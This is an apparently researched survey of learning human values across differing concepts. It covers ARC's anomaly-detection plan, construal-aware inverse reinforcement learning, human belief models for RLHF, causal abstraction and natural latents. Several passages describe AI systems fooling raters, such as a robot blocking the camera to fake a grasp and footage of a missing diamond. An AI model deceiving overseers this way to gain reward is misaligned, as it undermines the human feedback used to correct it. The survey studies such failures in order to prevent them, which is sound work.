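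In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors that used language models' internal features found anomalies well on some tasks but not on others. Anomaly detection is no longer essential to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* labels it "(Optional)" in a list of what ARC's current plan needs. The plan's main aim is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

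Testing a model on random inputs is a poor way to estimate how often something very rare happens, because even a large sample may contain no examples. ARC is therefore looking for methods that use the network's internal structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

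The theoretical work so far concerns simple networks with random weights, and the Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for these networks. The goal is still to detect misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director promised to spend six months finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and address misalignment.

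The new plan also requires a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. If the function scores states of the world, it still needs a translation map. If it scores only outputs, it could give a perfect score to footage of a diamond that is no longer there. The optional anomaly detector is meant to catch that mistake.

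## Learning values from people whose concepts differ from the AI's, 2023–2025

In practice, AI systems use people's choices and ratings to learn a scoring function like the one ARC's plan needs. Those choices and ratings depend on both what a person wants and how she understands her situation, so a system that understands the situation differently can draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants, even from good data. From 2023, several researchers tried to correct for this by having the system model the person's concepts or beliefs along with her values.

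Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique that CIRL builds on, looks for a reward function that would make a person's recorded actions the best choice. The system can then use that function in situations the record doesn't cover, for example by predicting that someone who never eats spinach at home will avoid it in restaurants.

The record of a person's behaviour never determines a single reward function. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero for everything would make any behaviour optimal. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a margin. Nearly all methods also assume that the person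 plans well, apart from random slips, using an accurate model of her surroundings.

### Alice and the bakery

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) challenge the last assumption. In their example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

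Let $\zeta$ be the record of Alice's states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and let $T$ be the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. The usual method finds the probability of each reward function $R$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(R) \prod_t \pi_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{(R,T)}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a near-optimal planner with reward $R$ and transition rule $T$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Rane and colleagues replace the true rule with $\tilde T$, the rule Alice plans with. They call it her construal, a term from psychological research on how people leave out details of a problem to save effort. The observer doesn't know $\tilde T$, so it infers both at once:

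$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde T) \prod_t \pi_{(R,\tilde T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Some made-up numbers show what difference this makes. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the fast-food restaurant, and has a 50% chance of knowing about unlocked buildings. If she thinks she can reach both places, she goes to her favourite 95% of the time. If she thinks she can reach only the restaurant, she always goes there. The observer watches her in three neighbourhoods. In the first, an open street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant.

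| Hypothesis about Alice | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about unlocked buildings | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about them | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who takes her knowledge for granted compares only the first two rows and gives the bakery a 5% chance of being her favourite. One who considers all four rows gives it 91%. The trip along the open street accounts for much of this difference. After a single courtyard trip alone, the second observer would give the bakery 35%, which is still wrong, though less confidently so than 5%.

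Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much can go wrong. It limits the difference in value, on the true task, between the policies that the two kinds of observer would learn:

$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{\gamma \, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} \| T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \|_1$$

$|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and the last factor measures how far the two transition rules disagree. The simulations are better evidence that the gap can be large, because an upper limit can't show that. This limit is also loose in Alice's case. If she believes that a door is a wall, the last factor is 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is then 180 times the largest reward, although no two policies can differ by more than 20 times that amount.

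### The experiment with human participants

The simulations used mazes with two goals, a pink square and a yellow one. The obstacles were blue blocks, each three squares by three. Some blocks had notches, light blue squares that a person could walk through. Four simulated people each walked through three mazes. They differed in whether they understood notches and in which goal they preferred.

The standard method and the joint method did about equally well on people who understood notches. The important case is the person who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches, because she can reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

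Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people moving replays of the same paths. After each set of three replays, participants answered two true-or-false questions: whether the walker realized she could go through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow.

| Simulated walker | Participants who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
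| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

Most people therefore avoided the standard method's mistake. Their answers about preferences had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, though both correlations are based on only four scenarios, and the methods differ mainly in one of them. The instructions also helped by explaining that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a walker always picks her preferred colour if she thinks she can reach it. So the experiment is good evidence that people can reason about how someone else sees a maze when they know that person may see it differently. It is weaker evidence about whether they would think of this unprompted, and 30% got the hard case wrong even with these instructions.

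### A different belief or a different concept?

The maze is at most a mild form of ontology mismatch. Alice and the observer have the same list of locations and the same two goals, and disagree only about where a person can walk. Her reward function therefore applies to the observer's states without translation, and "what Alice wants" has a definite meaning.

*Concept Alignment*, by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), gives the example of equal quantities of juice poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. Young children say the tall glass has more, even though they watched the pouring, so an adult and a child might struggle to agree on a fair share. Suppose an AI wants to give two such children equal amounts, as they understand "amount". The AI's model has separate concepts of height and volume, while the children have a single concept that follows height in some cases and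 volume in others. Learning how the children expect juice to behave would help the AI predict their complaints, but would not determine which quantity it should equalize.

That paper also gives a reason to doubt that shared words are enough to show that an AI understands us. It borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both meanings fit everything the linguist can observe. The paper concludes that a common conceptual structure, rather than fluent conversation, should count as evidence of understanding. This supports the commenter's point to Ngo that an AI could predict how people use words without using them to refer to the same things.

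The joint method also has a practical limit. The maze designers knew that notches were the one feature people might miss, so the program had only two construals to consider. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless features and that a hard-coded list would be clearly insufficient. A longer list also gives the observer more ways to explain away what people do. In one of their examples, someone who doesn't apply for financial support may not know she is eligible. But some people know about the money and don't want it, and an observer that can always assume ignorance may never conclude that they don't.

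### Ratings of events that people can't fully see

Many AI systems learn from ratings instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns a reward function from their choices. However, the behaviour can fool the raters. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

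*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studied how to learn from such raters. If designers know the probability $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ that a rater assigns to each possible sequence of states $\vec s$ after seeing observations $\vec o$, they can correct for her mistakes. In tests with a simulated rater, this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF did not. But people don't have beliefs about complete sequences of states, so the paper suggested that it would be more practical to model their expectations about the features they care about. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* similarly proposed to model what raters know, by adjusting the standard formula for predicting which of two outputs a rater will prefer.

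*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) developed the suggestion about features into a general theory. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The theory allows the rater to have her own ontology and specifies what we can and can't learn from her feedback.

### What a human belief model contains

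A trajectory $\xi$ is a complete course of events, and an observation $o$ is what the rater sees of it. Her belief model has four parts.

The feature set $\Omega$ contains the things the person cares about, such as whether the robot grasped the object. Her values are a list $v$ that gives each feature a number for how much she likes or dislikes it.

The ontology $\Lambda$ turns these values into a return for each trajectory, a number for how good the trajectory really is by her lights. If $\lambda(\xi)$ lists the features that $\xi$ actually has, then

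$$(\Lambda v)(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot v$$

where the dot means that we multiply each feature by its value and add up the results.

The feature-belief function $E$ turns the same values into feedback. If $\varepsilon(o)$ lists the features she believes are present after seeing $o$, her score for the observation is

$$(E v)(o) = \varepsilon(o) \cdot v$$

Finally, $V$ is the space of permitted values. Designers can use it to include what they already know, for instance that she doesn't care about a certain feature.

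In ARC's terms, $\lambda$ is the direct translator and $\varepsilon$ is the human simulator. ARC wanted only the direct translator, but Lang and Forré need both and must be able to tell them apart.

### How much the feedback leaves open

Suppose the rater has given so much feedback that the designers know $Ev$ exactly, for every observation. Some other list of values $v'$ in $V$ fits this feedback if $Ev' = Ev$. Since $E$ is linear, that is the same as $E(v' - v) = 0$, which means that the difference $k = v' - v$ belongs to the kernel of $E$, written $\ker E$, the set of all lists that $E$ turns into zero. Because $V$ is a linear space, $k$ belongs to $V$ as well. Conversely, adding any such $k$ to $v$ gives permitted values that fit the feedback. The returns under $v'$ are $\Lambda v' = \Lambda v + \Lambda k$, so the returns that remain possible are the true ones plus any member of

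$$\Lambda(\ker E \cap V)$$

This set is the ambiguity. It vanishes, meaning that it contains only zero, when every permitted change in her values that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves the returns unchanged. Her values may still be uncertain even then. For example, if two features always occur together, both in fact and in her beliefs, nobody can tell how much of their joint value belongs to each, but this doesn't affect the return of any trajectory under consideration.

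The robot's trick is simple enough to calculate by hand. We write $v_g$ for the value of "grasped" and $v_f$ for the value of "in front", meaning that the hand blocks the view.

| Trajectory | True features (grasped, in front) | Features the rater believes in | True return | Her feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps the object | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | $v_g$ | $v_g$ |
| The robot puts its hand in front of the object | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | $v_f$ | $v_g$ |

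Suppose a successful grasp is worth 1 to her and a blocked view is worth nothing. She scores both trajectories 1. Ordinary RLHF would treat her scores as correct and reward the trick as much as the grasp. A system with her belief model can infer only that $v_g = 1$. The kernel of $E$ contains every list of the form $(0, t)$, and $\Lambda$ maps each one to an extra return of 0 for the first trajectory and $t$ for the second, so the trick could be worth anything. This uncertainty is better than a confident mistake, but the system still can't infer that the trick is worthless.

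Designers can remove the ambiguity in two ways. If they are sure she doesn't care about a blocked view, they can choose $V$ so that $v_f$ is always 0. Otherwise they can collect more feedback. Suppose she sees the robot grasp an object and then wave its hand in front of the camera, so that she believes the features are $(1, 1)$. She scores this $v_g + v_f$, and subtracting $v_g$ gives $v_f$, the value of a blocked view, even if she never notices the original trick. When $V$ contains all possible values, the general condition for removing the ambiguity is that each trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of feature lists she would believe after some observations. Here $(0, 1) = (1, 1) - (1, 0)$.

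### When the AI's features can stand in for the human's

All of this requires the designers to know the rater's features, which is close to assuming that the pointers problem is solved. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a notion they call covering. A second belief model, with different features $\hat\Omega$ and its own $\hat\Lambda$, $\hat E$ and $\hat V$, covers the rater's model if, for each list of values she is permitted to have, some list in $\hat V$ gives the same returns and feedback.

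If the covering model also has no ambiguity, the designers can use it in place of hers. They look for any list $\hat v$ in $\hat V$ that reproduces her feedback. Because the model covers hers, some list $\hat w$ in $\hat V$ reproduces both her feedback and the true returns. Since $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ agree on the feedback and there is no ambiguity, they also agree on the returns. So $\hat v$ gives the true returns, even though the designers never found out what her features were.

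One way to get covering is a linear ontology translation, a matrix $\Psi$ that recovers the rater's features from the AI's:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \Psi \hat\lambda(\xi) \qquad \varepsilon(o) = \Psi \hat\varepsilon(o)$$

The first equation concerns what happens, and the second concerns what she believes. If both hold, then $\lambda(\xi) \cdot v = \hat\lambda(\xi) \cdot (\Psi^\top v)$, where $\Psi^\top$ is $\Psi$ with its rows and columns swapped, and the same identity holds for $\varepsilon$. So putting the values $\Psi^\top v$ on the AI's features gives the same results as putting $v$ on hers, as long as $\hat V$ allows those values. The translation map $\Psi$ has to exist, but the designers don't have to find it.

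Some simple concepts are not linear in the AI's features. Suppose the AI has one feature for each of a robot's two fingers, equal to 1 if that finger is touching the object and 0 otherwise. The rater counts the object as grasped only when both fingers are touching it. If the fingers always touch the object together, the average of the two features equals the rater's concept. If either finger can touch it alone, no weighted sum works, because each weight would have to be 0 and the two would have to add up to 1. The AI would need another feature for both fingers touching at once.

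Giving the AI's model a great many features makes covering easier, because some combination is more likely to fit whatever the rater cares about. But the feedback also has to determine the value of each new feature, so ambiguity becomes more likely.

The ventilated patient shows how the two requirements conflict. The AI has features for heartbeat and brain function, while the principal has only the concept "alive". Every patient she has rated had both or neither, and she gave 1 to the living and 0 to the dead. Any weights for heartbeat and brain function that add up to 1 reproduce her ratings. If $q$ is the weight on heartbeat, a brain-dead patient on a ventilator has a return of $q$, and plan B again scores $0.3 + 0.6q$. Her feedback doesn't determine $q$, and the kernel calculation shows this before anyone acts on a guess. She could settle it by rating such a patient with full knowledge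 of the facts, but that would again be a new judgement.

### Foundation models as a source of features

Lang and Forré propose to build covering models from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Such a network has internal features for a huge range of things, and those might include the rater's concepts, or at least let a linear map recover them. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, could help extract them. The designers would use the network's representation of a whole trajectory as $\hat\lambda(\xi)$, and its representation of what the rater would believe after seeing an observation as $\hat\varepsilon(o)$. They would then use $\hat\varepsilon(o)$ to fit values to her feedback, and $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ to score trajectories.

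The representation of her beliefs is probably harder to get. A capable network might recognize the trick from the robot's footage, and the designers might mistake its interpretation of the scene for hers. They would then record that she saw features $(0, 1)$ and gave a score of 1, and the system would infer that she likes having her view blocked. Wentworth's AI made the same kind of error when it concluded that someone wanted mass killings kept out of the news. To avoid this error, the network has to represent a mistaken human belief separately from its own. *When Your AIs Deceive You* had considered letting people question the AI about what happened. This might avoid the need to model human beliefs, but it would require translating the AI's ontology into a human one.

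Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that preferences depend on what raters think the agent can do, as well as on their beliefs about the observed events. For example, someone might approve of a robot reaching for a high shelf only if she trusts it not to drop things. A belief model that leaves out this trust would attribute her approval or disapproval to her values.

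The theory also assumes that the rater's ontology stays fixed. She can be wrong about which features are present, but "grasped" has a true value in every trajectory, and she never replaces it with a better concept. The theory doesn't cover Demski's believer in ghosts, because the list $\lambda(\xi)$ would need an entry for how happy the ancestors really are. Returns must also be linear in her features, so if she values a grasp only when the object is unbroken, "grasped and unbroken" must be a separate feature.

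The covering theorem also applies to only a single set of trajectories. A translation that holds for everything a robot does today may fail on trajectories that a more capable robot could produce later. For example, the average of two fingers fails once one finger can touch alone. Including those later trajectories in the set would make the guarantee more useful, but $\Psi$ would then have to fit events that no one has seen or rated.

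Lang and Forré do not test the proposal. Nobody yet knows whether a foundation model's features cover those of any real person, or whether designers can extract a good enough account of that person's beliefs. The exact theorem also doesn't cover cases where a linear map recovers the person's concepts only approximately, which is the most designers could realistically expect from a trained network.

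## When one model's variables can be translated into another's, 2017–2025

Lang and Forré's guarantee requires a translation map to exist, but nobody has to find it. Two models that predict the world equally well don't always have such a map between them, because they can make exactly the same predictions with latent variables that don't match.

### Three explanations of the same symptoms

Suppose that 41% of a clinic's patients have both a cough and a fever, 41% have neither, 9% have only a cough and 9% have only a fever. A doctor explains this by a hidden illness that affects half the patients. Each symptom appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of the others, so the share with both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

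An AI could explain the same figures by a hidden condition that is present in every patient with a cough and in no one else. Half of the patients have this condition. A fever appears in 82% of them and 18% of the others, so the share with both symptoms is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Another AI could swap the roles of the two symptoms.

| Model | Patients with both symptoms | Chance that a patient with only a cough has the hidden condition |
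|---|---|---|
| The doctor's illness | 41% | 50% |
| Condition that always brings a cough | 41% | 100% |
| Condition that always brings a fever | 41% | 0% |

The models also make the same predictions about the other combinations of symptoms, so records of more patients would never provide evidence for one model over another. But if the doctor asks the AI to reduce illness, it matters which hidden variable the AI takes her to mean.

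Statisticians say that a latent variable like this is not identifiable. Two symptoms have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 1, so the records supply only three independent numbers. That is too few to determine the five in a model like the doctor's: the share of ill patients, and the chance of each symptom with and without the illness. With a third symptom, both counts would be seven. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, showed that three symptoms are enough to determine such a model, apart from exceptional cases and the choice of which group to call ill.

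That result assumes that the latent variable has only two values. With four, the AI's latent variable could record whether the cough and the fever are each present, and the model would fit any data about three symptoms. So more data can identify a latent variable only within a family of models that someone has already chosen.

### Intervening before or after translating

A causal model also predicts the effects of interventions, which are changes that someone makes from outside. If the doctor is right, a medicine that suppresses the cough won't lower the fever. A model in which the cough causes the fever could fit the clinic's records just as well, but it would predict that the medicine lowers the fever.

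Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, used interventions to define when a coarse model is consistent with a detailed one. One route is to work out an intervention's effects in the detailed model and translate the result into coarse terms. The other is to translate the intervention and work out its effects in the coarse model. The map is acceptable if both routes give the same answer for every intervention under consideration. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the condition is

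$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the detailed model after intervention $i$, and $\tau$ translates its states into coarse ones. $H$ is the coarse model, and $\omega(i)$ is the coarse version of the intervention.

For example, suppose a detailed model of a room has two heaters with outputs of $a$ and $b$ kilowatts, and gives the temperature as $10 + 5(a + b)$ degrees. A coarse model has only two variables, total heating $h = a + b$ and temperature $t = 10 + 5h$. If someone sets the heaters to 1 and 2 kilowatts, the detailed model gives 25 degrees. This intervention translates to "set $h$ to 3" in the coarse model, which also gives 25 degrees.

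If the second heater is moved next to an open window, the temperature becomes $10 + 5a + 2b$. Outputs of 1 and 2 kilowatts then give 19 degrees, while outputs of 2 and 1 give 22. Both settings translate to "set $h$ to 3", but the coarse model can give only one temperature for that, so no rule connecting $h$ to $t$ makes the map acceptable. Total cholesterol has a similar defect. Two diets can raise it by the same amount but affect the risk of heart disease differently, depending on how much of the increase is LDL cholesterol.

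This test can rule out translations that fit every observation, but its result depends on the choice of interventions and effects. Suppose a coarse model has two states, alive and dead, and the only intervention is to switch off the ventilator. Healthy patients survive, but a brain-dead patient loses her heartbeat. If she counts as alive beforehand, the intervention kills her but not the healthy patients, and the translation fails because the coarse model has no variable that explains the difference. If she counts as dead beforehand, the intervention changes no one's state, so the translation passes.

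But if the coarse model is used to predict whether a patient's body stays warm, the ventilated patient must count as alive. A model used for both purposes needs a third state. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that modellers have to specify interventions well, and here the choice of interventions affects who counts as alive.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), by Beckers and Halpern, introduced stricter conditions. In what they called a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must depend on its own separate group of detailed variables. The two heaters meet this condition, since $h$ depends on their outputs and $t$ on the room's temperature. Trained neural networks usually don't, because they tend to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. So researchers often first describe the network's state in new coordinates, for instance by rotating the space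 of possible neuron values, and then look for separate groups.

Geiger and colleagues show that such a change of description can introduce a variable that no part of the original circuit computes. In their example task, there are two pairs of pictures, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit compares each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. Another circuit compares the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, so no part of it compares the second pair. The second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair equals the final answer, so a reversible change of variables turns the second circuit into the first, and this map passes the intervention test. But the second circuit has no single value that represents "the second pair matches", so someone would have to rewrite a function to change it.

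It is unclear whether that circuit really represents the second pair. Geiger and colleagues answer only relative to a class of permitted translations, and they leave open which class is right. The choice matters because there may be many candidate translations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even the map between one detailed model and one coarse model isn't unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an abstraction of a model also carries over to any reversible redescription of that model.

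### What happens when every map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map's complexity, the intervention test is almost empty. Under five assumptions, they can map any neural network to any algorithm for the same task:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
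- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest how the map can do the algorithm's computation itself, so that the network needs only enough distinct states. Because each internal state identifies the input, the map can recover the input and calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated. When an experimenter changes one of the algorithm's variables, the map can select an internal state that makes the rest of the network produce the required output.

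The proof covers only interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs, which are the kind researchers normally use. They run a network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the main experiment with language models, the input names two people and describes one giving something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm's only inner variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

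A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The largest model started to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. Models that fail the task violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem evidently extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

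Linear maps followed the largest model's own performance much more closely, and came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. This suggests that linear maps are a better guide to what a network computes, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may perform part of the computation themselves.

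*Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But the paper doesn't recommend always using simple maps, because they could miss a real variable that a network stores non-linearly.

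Testing the map on new cases may be a better way to detect whether it is spurious. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, their map's accuracy fell sharply. But maps in their other experiments worked on unseen data, so passing an ordinary test doesn't rule out a spurious map.

The argument has a long history in philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related and not what they are like in themselves. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. For example, any seven pebbles can be given the structure of a seven-person family tree. Each pebble is paired with a person, and one pebble is defined as the "parent" of another whenever the paired people are parent and child. If any relation is allowed, knowing that the world has a certain structure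 means knowing only how many things it contains.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in 1988. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B for four minutes. A rock also changes slightly from minute to minute, so we can call its condition in the first and third minutes A and its condition in the second and fourth B. By this standard, the rock runs the machine's program.

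The rock matches only what the machine actually did, so one could object that a real implementation should also behave correctly if someone intervenes. Sutter and colleagues show that this requirement doesn't block Putnam's argument if the map can be arbitrarily complex, at least for the interventions their proof covers. According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers have presumed that causal conditions of this kind would block it. Sutter and colleagues' main assumptions are close to Newman's remaining requirement, since they mostly ensure that the network has enough different states.

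The existence of a map $\phi$ from an AI's states to a person's concepts is therefore only weak evidence that the AI has those concepts, and $\phi$ needs further restriction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered penalizing complex maps, but an honest translation might have to be complex when the two ontologies are very different.

### Natural latents

Wentworth put the restriction on the concepts instead of the map. He had long defended the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different minds in the same environment will use approximately the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a person can be sure that her latent variable is a function of an AI's, without knowing which latent variables the AI uses. (They call their two agents Alice and Bob.)

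The person and the AI each have a model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which could be measurements from different places or times. The latent variables are $\Lambda_P$ in the person's model and $\Lambda_A$ in the AI's. The theorem assumes that both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they may disagree about everything else.

It also assumes mediation, which means that each latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two observables. Once we know its value, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$:

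$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent variable. There are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. One example in *Natural Latents* is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no information about the state of a distant one.

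Given the theorem's assumptions, the person can be sure that $\Lambda_P$ is a function of $\Lambda_A$, whatever latent variable the AI uses, if and only if $\Lambda_P$ is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because each value of the AI's variable, $\Lambda_A$, determines the value of $\Lambda_P$. Given a value of $\Lambda_A$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. By redundancy, both equal $\Lambda_P$. If $\Lambda_P$ were 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1 - p$, then by independence $f_1(X_1)$ would be 1 while $f_2(X_2)$ was 0 with probability $p(1 - p)$. Since the two can never differ, this probability must be 0, so $p$ is either 0 or 1.

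The other half of the proof uses the AI's freedom to choose its latent variable. It could choose $X_1$ itself, because nothing more can be learned about $X_1$ once its value is known. It could also choose $X_2$. A guarantee that covers every choice must cover these two, so each observable alone must determine $\Lambda_P$, which is the redundancy condition.

The clinic's two AIs made these choices, one using the cough as its hidden condition and the other using the fever. The illness in the doctor's model explains the connection between the symptoms, but it isn't redundant, because each symptom is only 90% reliable and no function of the cough alone can recover the illness.

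When the conditions do hold, they supply the function $g_i$ that Wentworth wanted for each variable in a person's utility function. This function doesn't have to be linear, as Lang and Forré's does. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a forum post, describes natural latents as a bridge between a network's model and a person's, and relates them to the pointers problem. Natural latents might also prevent some ontological crises. If an old theory and a new one agree about two parts of the world, and the new theory's variables fully explain the connection between those parts, then the old theory's natural latents are functions of the new variables.

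### Approximate conditions and a biased coin

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. Let $H(\Lambda_P \mid \Lambda_A)$ be the average uncertainty about the person's variable once we know the AI's. Then

$$H(\Lambda_P \mid \Lambda_A) \leq \varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$$

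The mediation error $\varepsilon_{med}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still give about each other once we know $\Lambda_A$. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{red}$ is the largest uncertainty about $\Lambda_P$ that remains after seeing only one of the observables.

A forum post, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives a short alternative proof from standard inequalities. It also raises a philosophical worry about putting the latent variables into a joint probability distribution, because they exist only inside models. It suggests that anyone with this worry can use nearly the same proof with the lengths of computer programs in place of probabilities.

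To illustrate the approximation, suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the flips, because once we know it, one flip gives no information about another. The share of heads estimates the bias with a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or about 0.016. Dropping any one flip barely changes the estimate, by at most about 0.001.

That is a weak kind of redundancy. The strongest kind requires each flip alone to reveal the bias, which one flip can't do. According to a comment on *Natural Latents: The Math*, the strong condition gives much smaller errors when it holds. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the observations. If $X_1$ is the first 500 flips and $X_2$ is the last 500, each group gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 0.022, and the two estimates should nearly agree.

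*Natural Latents* calculates the errors for a simpler concept, whether a set of 1,000 flips has a majority of heads. Suppose every bias is equally likely at first, and someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second set usually shows which side had the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first set's majority. A more careful calculation lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, because the first set determines its own majority exactly.

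Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A bias within 0.03 of one half has a prior probability of about 6%, and for such a coin the majority could be either heads or tails. For most other coins, an AI that knows the bias can report the majority with near certainty.

Many latent variables are too noisy for any function of the observations to recover them, even approximately. An earlier version of the theorem covers noisy latent variables but needs an extra independence assumption and gives a less satisfying guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that every noisy natural latent has a counterpart without noise that meets the conditions almost as well. Two other researchers then found a counterexample to a step in the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim. The theorems above don't depend on that claim.

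### When predictions are only nearly the same

The assumption that both models give the same probabilities for the observables is harder to relax. An AI is useful partly because it predicts better than people do, so exact agreement is unlikely where its help matters most. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem can fail badly when two models agree only approximately.

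In their example, a channel carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output equals the input, while the other is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind.

For the agent who trusts the channel, the natural latent is the whole message, because it can be recovered from either the input or the output. For the other agent, the input and output have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents have errors of less than a billionth of a bit. The two predictive distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, but one latent contains a million bits and the other contains none.

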